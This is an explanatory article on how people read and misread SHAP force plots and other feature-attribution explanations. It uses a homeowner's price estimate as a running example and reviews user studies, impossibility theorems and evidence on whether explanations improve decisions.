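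The effect of this question mix can be estimated from the house-price experiment, where force plot readers gave about 12% fewer correct answers on ranking than bar chart readers. In the loan study, losing 12% of 5.7 points would have lowered their score by only 0.7 points. The same difficulty with the plot could therefore produce a clear deficit in one experiment and a very small one in the other. Readers actually scored 2.5 points lower with the force plot than with LIME, so other differences may also have contributed, including LIME's additional bar and table.

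The loan plots were also easier to read because they had 5 features where the house plots had 12, which meant fewer segments to compare and less crowded labels. Participants in the loan experiment had a tutorial and then saw seven cases with the same kind of chart, whereas those in the house-price experiment saw each type of chart once. People who saw the force plot second did better on additivity, which suggests that some familiarity helps, although theirs came from a different chart.

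Finally, the loan study was less able to detect a small difference, with about 73 readers for each chart. The house-price experiment had around 178, since each of its 267 participants used two of the three charts, and it could compare some people's answers across two charts. The loan study's 1.0-point gap between the force plot and the waterfall plot could easily be chance, and chance could just as easily have hidden a larger gap.

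The homeowner's situation combines features of both experiments. Her plot has only three segments, fewer than in either experiment, and the floor area segment is so much longer than the others that she would have little trouble ranking it first. But she has had no tutorial and will probably see only one plot, and neither team tested simple plots on people who had never been taught to read them.

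## Conclusions the plot does not support, and how often readers draw them

A homeowner can read the length of every segment on her plot correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. The plot explains only why the model's prediction is 50 above the average. She probably also wants to know whether an extension would pay for itself, or whether 250 is a fair price, and the coloured segments seem to answer both questions.

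### What would happen if a feature changed

Suppose a model prices homes only by their number of rooms. Homes with 4, 5 and 6 rooms are equally common, and the model prices them at 180, 230 and 220. The average price is 210, so the number of rooms contributes +20 for a five-room home. Its owner sees a red segment labelled "rooms" and concludes that a sixth room would raise the price, but the model would lower it by 10, to 220.

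The +20 compares five rooms with the average home, but the owner wants to compare five rooms with six. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with one feature in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The feature's contribution is positive, but the case already has the highest score the model can produce, so any change to the feature would lower the score.

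The size of a contribution is no more reliable than its sign. The homeowner's garden contributes +20, but paving it over would not lower her predicted price by 20. When only her floor area and road noise are known, the model's average prediction is 220, and learning about the garden raises it to 250. Under the marginal rule, the effect of paving depends on the background houses. If none of them has a garden, 220 is the model's prediction for her house without one, and paving would lower the prediction by 30. If half have a garden like hers and the rest have none, 220 is the average of 250 and 190, and the prediction would fall by 60. The contribution is smaller than either drop because it is an average that also includes the orders in which the garden becomes known before the floor area and adds only 10.

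Two features can also have equal contributions even when changing one would affect the prediction much more than changing the other. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Suppose there are two features, with values 1 and 10, so the prediction is 10. The average prediction is zero while either value is unknown, so whichever becomes known second adds 10. SHAP averages over the two possible orders, which gives each feature a contribution of 5. But raising the first feature by 1 would double the prediction to 20, while raising the second by 1 would increase it only to 11.

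### A general limit on what-if conclusions

The problem extends beyond these simple examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which Bilodeau and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, proves a result about all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for additivity. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

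The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, readers who use the contributions to infer how small changes to the case would change the prediction are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing, whatever rule they follow.

The rooms example shows why. Here is the original model next to a second one:

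| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Price with 4 rooms | 180 | 160 |
| Price with 5 rooms | 230 | 230 |
| Price with 6 rooms | 220 | 240 |
| Average | 210 | 210 |
| Contribution of 5 rooms | +20 | +20 |
| Effect of a sixth room | −10 | +10 |

The two models would produce identical force plots for a five-room home, with the same baseline, segment and prediction, so the owner can't tell from the plot whether a sixth room would raise or lower her price. Switching from SHAP to another method whose attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline wouldn't help, because with only one feature, any such method gives +20 for both models.

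Linear models are an exception. If a model adds a fixed amount per room, readers can calculate that amount exactly by dividing the contribution for rooms by the difference between the home's number of rooms and the average number. But they need to know that the model is linear and what the average is, and a force plot shows neither.

The theorem is also about guarantees, so it doesn't show how often the inference fails for ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a simple class of models for which the sign of the contribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time, and they report that conclusions drawn from SHAP on real data were about as accurate as chance. Their remedy is to run the model again with the changed input. For the owner of the five-room home, one extra run would give the answer, 220.

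The theorem limits what people can infer from methods that have two properties, both of which SHAP has. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof of a different claim, that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once.

### How often readers make the what-if inference

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The explanations concerned a model that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from seven features such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). There were four types:

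- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied (a "decision surface")
- a counterfactual, which is a sentence giving a small change that would alter the prediction
- the model itself, drawn as a decision tree or written as an equation.

None of these explanations was a SHAP plot. For each type, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second. For the bar chart, for example, the second statement was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The chart showed how much the features mattered but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

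| Explanation | Correct on what it showed | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The 39% comes directly from the paper, and the other figures in the last column are calculated from its regression coefficients. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%, so participants did worse than chance with the importance chart. Those who got the chart's second statement wrong were also more confident than those who got it right.

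Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are also the most misleading. The table supports this only loosely, since it compares just four types of explanation. The pattern did not hold for individual participants, as those who understood more of what the explanations showed were not significantly better or worse at noticing what was missing. More educated participants did somewhat better on both kinds of statement.

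A force plot probably makes the what-if inference more tempting than the importance chart did, because its colours show whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. In the 2026 house-price experiment by Collaris and colleagues, which used SHAP's own charts, 91% of participants drew this mistaken inference.

### What causes prices in the world

Running the model again with a different input shows only how the prediction would change, not the sale price. The −15 for road noise means the model predicts a lower price for this house partly because of its recorded noise level. Whether a sound barrier would make buyers pay more depends on the buyers. If noisy houses in the data also tend to be close to factories, the model may be using noise as a stand-in for closeness to factories, in which case a barrier would do little to raise the sale price.

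Real changes also rarely affect one feature at a time. An extension increases the floor area, but it may take up half the garden. The homeowner's plot has separate segments for floor area and garden size, and no information about how one affects the other.

Sarpong and Commey also write that most methods for dividing up a prediction describe associations relative to some reference data. The results have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data came about. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often.

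Readers bring their beliefs about the world to these charts. In a trial run for the study in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali and colleagues found that participants relied on their associations with labels such as "crime rate" instead of on what the charts showed, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. A homeowner's plot has to use real names, so she could make the same mistake. It is unclear how often people treat a contribution as a cause in the world, because the researchers in this section's reader studies didn't ask them.

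### Which features mattered

Even when the contributions are exact, a force plot can give the false impression that a feature with a long segment did a lot to decide the outcome, or that a feature with no segment did nothing.

Suppose a model values every flat in a fixed-price scheme at 200. It values other flats at 320 if they are on a quiet street and at 160 if they are beside a main road. The four combinations are equally common. One flat is in the scheme and beside a main road, so its predicted value is 200. The averages are:

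| Known | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 220 |
| In the scheme | 200 |
| Beside a main road | 180 |
| Both | 200 |

Learning about the scheme lowers the average by 20 if it comes first and raises it by 20 if it comes second, so the scheme contributes zero. Learning about the road lowers the average by 40 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so the road contributes −20. The plot would show a single blue segment, for the road. Yet the scheme fixes the value at 200, so moving this flat to a quiet street would not change the prediction.

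Huang and Marques-Silva base a series of objections on cases like this. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees the prediction and in which every feature is needed. For the flat, the only such set contains only the scheme, so the road is irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists the possible failures: an irrelevant feature can have a contribution, a relevant one can have none, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. All three occur in the example. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

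*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports how many of 65,536 functions had each of these failures, a total that matches the number of possible yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no inputs. An irrelevant feature had a nonzero contribution in 99.67% of the functions and outranked a relevant one in 61.72%. In 11.90%, a relevant feature had a contribution of zero. These percentages don't show how often predictions are affected, because a function counts even if the failure occurs in only one prediction. Most of the functions also look nothing like a model trained on data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves it to future research to find out how such functions are distributed.

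The main reply comes partly from the same researchers. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argue that the problem lies in the value function, v(S), rather than in Shapley's rule. In SHAP, v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S are known. They propose other value functions that depend on whether the prediction stays the same. For example, a set of known features can be worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. For the flat, knowing neither feature is worth 0, knowing only the road is worth 0, and knowing the scheme, with or without the road, is worth 1. Shapley's rule then gives the scheme 1 and the road 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a corrected score to be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

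A drawback of the correction is that the new scores add up to 1 instead of −20, the difference between the flat's value and the average, so a force plot in thousands could not show them. They explain what guarantees the prediction, while SHAP explains how far it is from the average. Someone who knew only that the flat was beside a main road would expect a lower value, and the −20 partly reflects that. The contribution is correct as part of an explanation of that difference, but it misleads an owner who takes it to mean that the road is costing her money.

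Kumar and colleagues had raised a different objection in 2020. The proof that Shapley's division is the only fair one relies on splitting the averages into pieces, dividing each piece separately and adding up the shares. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this step means much for models that are not themselves sums. Without it, other divisions also satisfy the remaining conditions. One splits the total equally among all features that have any effect, which would give the homeowner's floor area, garden and road noise 16.7 each. The objection also applies to the corrected scores of Létoffé and colleagues, which use a new value function but are still Shapley values.

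They also doubt that people want credit divided up. In an example they take from the literature on explanation, a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. If asked why a beetle with both mutations grew long wings, people would name the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. If the baseline is a beetle with none of the three conditions, Shapley's rule gives 2/3 of the credit to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. The rule therefore also ranks the temperature first, and differs from people's answer only in giving the mutations any credit.

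### From one case to the whole model

People who have seen a few explained predictions may feel that they know how the model works. A related effect is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil named in 2002. They found that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices and natural phenomena, and lower their ratings once they have to explain them.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for this effect with SHAP contributions. A moderator took 40 people through the study by video call, and another 107 did it alone through Prolific. Most had no practical knowledge of AI. They acted as private lenders on a loan website, where a model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default.

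The contributions appeared in a table, not in force plots. Each row was a loan request, and each cell was red or blue depending on whether the feature raised or lowered the risk, with a stronger colour for a larger contribution. Participants saw 16 requests at a time, could load more, and could enter a made-up request to see what the model would predict. At each stage they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7:

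| Stage | 40 with a moderator | 107 online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the contributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, participants predicted the model's output for new borrowers and picked the riskiest or safest of three. Of the eight questions, the moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the contributions. The online group ended up less sure of their understanding than before they saw any contributions.

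The size of the illusion depends on which drop in ratings one counts. Anyone who learns that they got three of eight questions right might lower their rating, whatever they had been studying. The written explanation is the stricter test because it gave participants no feedback. Ratings fell significantly after it in the moderated group, where 48% of participants lowered theirs, but not online. Online participants had explored the table for only 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8 minutes in the moderated group, and apparently put less effort into the writing too. No group took the test without contributions, so the study doesn't show whether the contributions helped or hurt.

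Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show how the errors arose. All six realised that features interact, but they often misjudged by how much. Some inferred incomplete rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and missed that gender also played a part in those cases. Some assumed that increasing a feature must always move the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

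The 2025 loan study by Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, which did include force plots, also found that people judge their own understanding poorly. The homeowner has even less information than Chromik's participants, because she sees only one case and can't try out others.

Training in machine learning does not remove the difficulty. Jalali and colleagues recruited 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, 22 of whom used SHAP and the rest LIME. The model classified Boston homes as low-, medium- or high-priced. Participants studied explanations of three low-priced homes, then answered questions about how each feature would affect the prediction for two new ones. The model was confident about the first, while the second was close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

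SHAP users scored 8.18 on average for the first home and 5.55 for the second, with 2 points for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. LIME users scored 5.42 and 6.0, not a significant difference. The SHAP result suggests that what people learn from explanations of clear cases is less useful for borderline ones. But there was only one home of each kind, and everyone saw them in the same order, so something else about the second home may have caused the drop. The LIME users' steadier scores make it less likely that the second home was simply harder, although many of them answered "I do not know" to a question about the first.

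The study also confirms that SHAP's self-adjusting scale misleads even experts who compare plots by eye. Eight SHAP users said the changing scales had misled them and they needed extra time to work out the real contributions.

Combining many plots gives a better picture of the whole model, but some questions still have no stable answer. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines the other, ranking them amounts to a coin flip.

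### Whether the prediction is right

SHAP does not use the true price, so a tidy plot with plausible features is not evidence that the prediction is accurate. The contributions add up to the predicted 250 whether the house later sells for 250 or 180.

Jalali and colleagues tested whether readers could foresee a model's mistakes. Participants saw one explained home from each price class, all of which the model had classified correctly. They were then asked what it would predict for two new homes, both of which it misclassified. The 22 SHAP users gave 44 answers, of which 15 were right, 20 were wrong and 9 were "I do not know". Fifteen of the 22 identified a home's true price class but did not foresee that the model would get it wrong. Expecting the model to be right was reasonable, since its accuracy was 93%, although the participants did not know that figure. They apparently found little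 in the explanations to make them expect a mistake.

The researchers then added explanations of homes that the model had misclassified and of borderline homes that it had classified correctly. With these explanations, participants got 23 of the 44 answers right. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because they were answering the same questions about the same two homes again.

Data scientists have made more serious errors with SHAP in their own work. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists using the SHAP library and other tools for interpreting models. According to Kumar and colleagues, many of them misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Chromik and colleagues add that the data scientists took the charts at face value and did not use them effectively to find faults in the data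 or the model.

People can find an explanation persuasive just because it agrees with common sense. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2018 field study in which Passi and Jackson followed a company's data science team. Managers saw a list of a model's most important features and declared the model useful because several of them matched their intuitions about the business. When other features did not match, a data scientist explained that such models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not know, which gave the managers a reason to accept the model despite the mismatch.

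The later evidence on expertise is mixed. Jalali's SHAP users interpreted the explanations better if they had more years of experience. In the 2026 house-price experiments, people who said they knew more about AI did slightly worse. Both results could hold if years of practical work help more than general knowledge of AI, but neither study tested that. A lender that relies on its staff to catch misreadings before a plot reaches a customer would therefore need to test the staff as well.

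## Whether people decide better with the explanation

A homeowner who avoids every misreading of her plot still has a decision to make, such as what asking price to set. The plot is useful for that decision if it leads her to a better price than the bare prediction of 250 would have. Many studies measure something easier, and researchers often blur four different outcomes:

- Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation. The homeowner may find her plot clear and attractive.
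- Trust is how reliable they believe the model to be. She may come to think that its estimates are usually right.
- Reliance is how far they follow the model's output. If she had 220 in mind and lists the house at 240 after seeing the prediction, she has moved two thirds of the way towards it.
- Accuracy is how good the resulting decision is. Her asking price is accurate if it is close to what buyers will pay.

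People's satisfaction, trust and reliance can all rise while the accuracy of their decisions stays the same or falls. More trust is not always an improvement. In the 2025 loan study by Kaufman and colleagues, people who understood the charts better tended to trust the unfair model less.

People's ratings of an explanation do not show whether it improves their decisions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports on heartbeats increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls this "practical utility", but the survey collected only ratings. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) has a results section headed "Explanations did not significantly impact on the decision-making". That section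 reports no significant change in satisfaction, trust, understanding or reassurance when healthcare professionals got an explanation with the model's recommendation, but their decisions could still have changed.

### The comparison that isolates the explanation

To test whether a force plot improves decisions, researchers have to randomly assign people to see either the prediction alone or the same prediction with the plot. If doctors instead predict complications better with a risk score and a force plot than with no help, the score alone might account for all of the improvement.

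*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) uses a design that can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. Participants accept or reject loan requests. Some get no AI help, some get a prediction with the model's confidence and accuracy, and some get all of that plus the Shapley contribution of each feature. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of adding the contributions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) puts SHAP charts in a chat assistant alongside other explanations and a tool for trying out changed loan applications, so any benefit from the assistant could not be attributed to the SHAP charts alone.

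A study also has to include cases that the model gets wrong. If every prediction were right, anything that made people follow the model more often would raise their accuracy, even a plot with random segments.

Suppose an estate agent has to judge whether the asking price of each of 100 houses is too high. A model gives a yes-or-no answer for each house and is right for 70 of them. For the other 30, the agent decides correctly by rejecting the model's answer.

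| | Prediction alone | Prediction plus plot |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when the model was right (70 houses) | 49 | 54 |
| Followed when the model was wrong (30 houses) | 12 | 17 |
| Followed in total | 61 | 71 |
| Correct decisions | 49 + 18 = 67 | 54 + 13 = 67 |

With the plot, the agent accepts ten more of the model's answers but does not make more correct decisions, because five of those ten answers are wrong. The plot would look like a success in a study that measured only acceptance.

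Even a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the agent has become better at spotting errors. Suppose the plot made the agent follow the model 10 percentage points more often whether it was right or wrong. The agent would then follow 56 of the 70 right answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, and would make 56 + 15 = 71 correct decisions, four more than before. In general, if a model is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases and people follow it more often by *d* regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy changes by

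$$d\,(2a-1)$$

For the agent, this is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The result is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time, so an explanation that only persuades people to follow a fairly good model will still raise their accuracy. To see whether people have become more discerning, researchers need to report separately how often people follow right answers and how often they reject wrong ones.

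*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied written explanations rather than SHAP plots. Participants followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6% of the time) than without them (69.9%), but overrode wrong advice about as often (37.7% with, 40.0% without). Overall performance improved by a few points, but the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

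### Lay readers steering a model to a target

Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *Outcome-Explorer*, gave force plots to 18 people aged 19 to 35 with no expertise in machine learning and asked them to use the plots to change a prediction. In the housing task, a participant might start with a home priced at $35,000 and have to lower its predicted price to $25,000 with as few and as small changes to its features as possible. Participants did a similar task with diabetes data.

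Everyone used two interfaces to the same model, in varying order. One had boxes for changing the features, a SHAP bar chart of each feature's importance to the model as a whole, and a variant of the force plot for the current prediction. The other was an interactive causal diagram, in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. For example, distance from the city affects the amount of industry, which affects property tax, which affects the price. If a user sets the property tax by hand, the arrows leading into it fade, because industry can no longer affect the price through the tax.

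Once a user has fixed some features, changing others may have no effect on the prediction. Hoque and Mueller treated these wasted changes as a sign of how well people understood the model.

| Average | SHAP charts | Causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to features that had no effect | 5.68 | 3.00 |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 |
| Self-rated understanding of the model (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 6.11 |
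| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 5.96 |

Participants made 47% fewer wasted changes with the diagram, a statistically significant difference. They also rated it easier to use and felt they understood the model better, but trusted the two interfaces about equally. The total number of changes and the time taken did not differ significantly.

Hoque and Mueller explain the similar totals by suggesting that diagram users made more changes to the features that did matter. Their averages hardly support this, because subtracting the wasted changes from the total leaves about 7.1 useful changes with SHAP and 7.2 with the diagram. Nearly all of the difference in the totals therefore comes from the wasted changes, and 18 people may have been too few to detect it among so much variation.

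People using SHAP changed features even when the charts showed that those features had zero importance. Some thought these features might begin to matter later or might act through other features. They were wrong about this model, but the suspicion was reasonable, because changing a feature whose contribution is zero can still affect the prediction. The fading arrows showed directly which changes would have no effect, which the SHAP charts could not do.

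The study is good evidence that a causal diagram is better than SHAP charts for finding out how to change this kind of prediction. It doesn't show whether the SHAP charts were better than no explanation, because no one did the task with only the input boxes and the prediction. People could also learn a lot by changing a value and watching the result, so they may have relied little on the charts. Getting the model to predict a price of 25 is also different from making a good decision about a house.

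### Changing one's mind

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured reliance more directly. They asked people recruited through Prolific to predict whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants studied a table of grades and background facts and made an initial prediction. They then saw the AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the 15, and made a final prediction. The analysis covers 283 people, none of whom reported a job that would make them an expert in student support.

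Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion. Others also saw which features had influenced it, shown by highlighting in the table, as text or as a bar chart. The text and the bar chart used SHAP contributions. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the estimated odds of switching to its answer were 4.9 times as high with the bar chart as with no explanation, but this estimate is very imprecise (plausible range 1.2 to about 21). The text had a similar effect.

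People should switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right and keep their own when it is wrong. Across all groups, they switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but the explanations do not seem to have improved it. Among participants with some experience of AI, those with the bar chart switched more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%). These subgroups are small and the paper reports no test of the difference, so the safest reading is that the chart made people more willing to switch but not more selective.

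The comparison with the bare suggestion has another weakness. The participants without explanations took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the AI's suggestions by hand. The bar chart and text groups took part later and saw suggestions from a real model. The later round also removed people who failed an attention check in the questionnaire. Either change might explain part of the difference in switching.

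Many participants barely looked at the explanations, spending less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and its explanation in 45% of cases. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to test attention, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, which probably gave them little reason to read on. In general, participants took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. A homeowner who expected 250 may likewise spend less time on her plot than one who expected 300.

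Even so, the share of correct answers rose from 65.5% for first choices to 72.3% for final ones. This was no better than always accepting the suggestion, which would have given 73%.

### Students checking a model's alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) provides the cleanest comparison of a prediction with and without SHAP. Its participants were students with some knowledge of machine learning, so they were neither lay readers nor professionals. In alert processing, a person reviews cases that a model has flagged, such as suspicious payments, and decides which are false alarms.

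In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates in an introductory machine-learning course judged people whom a model had classified as earning over $50,000 a year. They always saw the person's five features, the model's confidence and the base value. They judged ten cases without SHAP contributions and then the same ten with them.

The students' accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. Using an equivalence test, Weerts and colleagues concluded that the true difference was smaller than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the absence of a significant difference, which can also result from a small sample. In a separate set of tasks, the students reported almost the same mental effort with SHAP as without it.

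However, the study's design made it likely that any difference would be small. The students saw the contributions for each case after they had already answered it, so they may have kept their first answer to avoid the effort of reconsidering.

The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each case to one group with SHAP and to another group without it. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students in computer science or data science, judged predictions about pupils' mathematics grades, using 13 features. SHAP again made no significant difference, but this result is much less precise. If accuracy without SHAP were 50%, the estimate would imply 53% with SHAP, with a plausible range of 33% to 72%.

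The explanations did affect how participants reasoned. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw that absences contributed heavily to the prediction mentioned them in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 people without SHAP. Weerts and colleagues found similar changes in five of 14 cases. In the first experiment, students took an explanation that matched their intuition as a sign that the prediction was right. If the explanation seemed odd, they mentally adjusted the model's confidence. Both responses would improve accuracy only if the students' intuitions were a good guide to the model's errors, and apparently they were not.

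### Anaesthesiologists and a warning system

The most impressive improvement comes from Prescience, the operating-theatre system that introduced the force plot, according to the SHAP library's README. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues describe it in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017). Prescience estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall to 92% or lower, and draws a bar showing features that raise the risk in purple and features that lower it in green.

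Five practising anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations and rated the risk of low oxygen, either before the operation began or, during it, for the next five minutes. Each had the system's help for about half of the cases. The results are AUC values. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with low oxygen gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

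| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly did better with the system, but the test can't show whether the explanation helped, because no one saw the risk score without it. The score alone could account for the entire improvement, since doctors who copied it would have reached 0.83 and 0.81. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when the doctors departed from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. So even with the explanations, the doctors' corrections didn't improve on the model on average, although without the explanations they might have copied it less or corrected it even more badly.

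The paper also estimates that doctors who now anticipate 15% of such episodes could anticipate 30% with the system, or about 2.4 million more a year in the United States. The estimate assumes that the replays represent real operations, but low oxygen was deliberately common in them. About a third of the moments the doctors judged came shortly before an episode. The statistical tests resampled these moments, not the doctors, so they provide little evidence of how much the benefit would vary among doctors other than these five.

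### What clinicians like and trust

The clinician studies of 2026 mostly concern satisfaction and trust. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. All of them saw the same patient's predicted risk with a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a rule. They widely preferred SHAP because the chart was intuitive, found the rule too superficial, and valued the counterfactual for suggesting what to do. (Haas and colleagues caution that a counterfactual describes a change in the model's inputs and is not a treatment plan.)

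*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order of preference among 39 nurses and physicians, though it calculated feature contributions with Integrated Gradients instead of SHAP. On a scale from −2 to +2, participants' average agreement that the explanation had increased their trust in the model was 0.54 for contributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules.

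Brown and colleagues also used a measure closer to behaviour, asking the clinicians to rank the five features that they thought best indicated the patient's risk and letting them change the ranking after each explanation. The clinicians changed the most ranks after seeing contributions, but fewer than one on average. The researchers say that explanations can improve clinicians' decisions by highlighting important features. Their experiment could not show this, because all five patients were synthetic cases that the model classified as high-risk. The patients had no later outcomes against which to check the clinicians' judgements, and the clinicians had no opportunity to reject a false alarm.

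In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of 16 studies, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026) found that staff considered such systems useful and used the explanations mainly to check the output, though some worried about relying too much on the system. Staff also had difficulty interpreting SHAP plots. In one study, a clinician in a children's intensive care unit complained of the "mental gymnastics" that a chart would require at three in the morning. These findings may be compatible with the interviews in Germany, since clinicians could prefer SHAP to two alternatives in a calm setting and still find it hard to use during a shift.

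People's use of explanations is also weak evidence that the explanations are valuable. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their schedules, and nurses who used them more were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46). But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at the explanations, and the study did not test whether the nurses understood them.

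### Why the results differ

The anaesthesiologists improved greatly and the students hardly at all, but these results do not conflict over SHAP because the studies made different comparisons. The anaesthesiologists' study compared having both a prediction and an explanation with having neither, while the students had the prediction in both conditions. Spillner's results are also consistent with the students', because people can follow a model more often without becoming much more accurate.

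In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that their 320 participants tended to follow predictions more often when given written explanations, including when the predictions were wrong, but were not significantly more accurate than with the prediction alone. They note that this agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which adding explanations based on features or rules often did not improve on showing only the prediction.

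One exception is a study described by Haas and colleagues, in which radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model, than with the model's output alone. The type of task may explain the difference. A radiologist can examine the part of the image that a heatmap highlights, whereas a long segment for "age" in a force plot refers to a number the reader already has and gives them nothing further to check. But even the radiologists with heatmaps overruled the model's mistakes less often.

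Whether an explanation helps also depends on how accurate the model is compared with the person. Spillner's participants and the anaesthesiologists were both less accurate than the model when working alone, and did no better than the model when working with it. Any explanation that made them defer to the model more would probably have raised their average accuracy. If the model were usually wrong when people disagreed with it, the same explanation would lower their accuracy. Two studies of the same plot could therefore have opposite results simply because one used a better model.

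People who know the subject can notice that a contribution makes no sense, but they may also reject a correct prediction because its reasons are unfamiliar. Experience with AI seems to make people more cautious in general. In Spillner's study, participants with AI experience were misled less often than those without it (32% of the time versus 40%), but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions (47% versus 51%).

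The number of features may also matter. The students in the alert study could read all 5 or 13 features, so seeing the contributions could only change how much weight they gave each one. Prescience used 3,905 features during an operation, far more than an anaesthesiologist could review in five minutes, so a chart that highlights a drop in the patient's breathing volume might save time. To test this, researchers would need to replay the same operations to another group of anaesthesiologists who saw the risk score without the purple and green bar.

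## Explaining a prediction to a lay reader

A website can explain the 250 to the homeowner with a force plot, but it can also use another chart, put the explanation in words, or show her what would change the estimate. The right choice depends on what she wants to know, so a sensible procedure starts there:

1. Find out which question the reader is asking.
2. Decide whether contributions answer it, or whether the reader needs to know what would change the result.
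3. Put the baseline into words.
4. Choose text, a chart or both.
5. State what the reader can't conclude.
6. Test the explanation on people like the intended readers.

### Finding the question

Contributions answer only one of the questions that people commonly ask about a prediction:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Why is my estimate above the average? | Contributions |
| What would the estimate be without the garden? | A second run of the model |
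| What would have got my loan approved? | A counterfactual |
| Is 250 a fair price? | Recent sales of similar houses, and the model's past errors |
| Does the lender's model treat women worse than men? | Predictions for many applicants |

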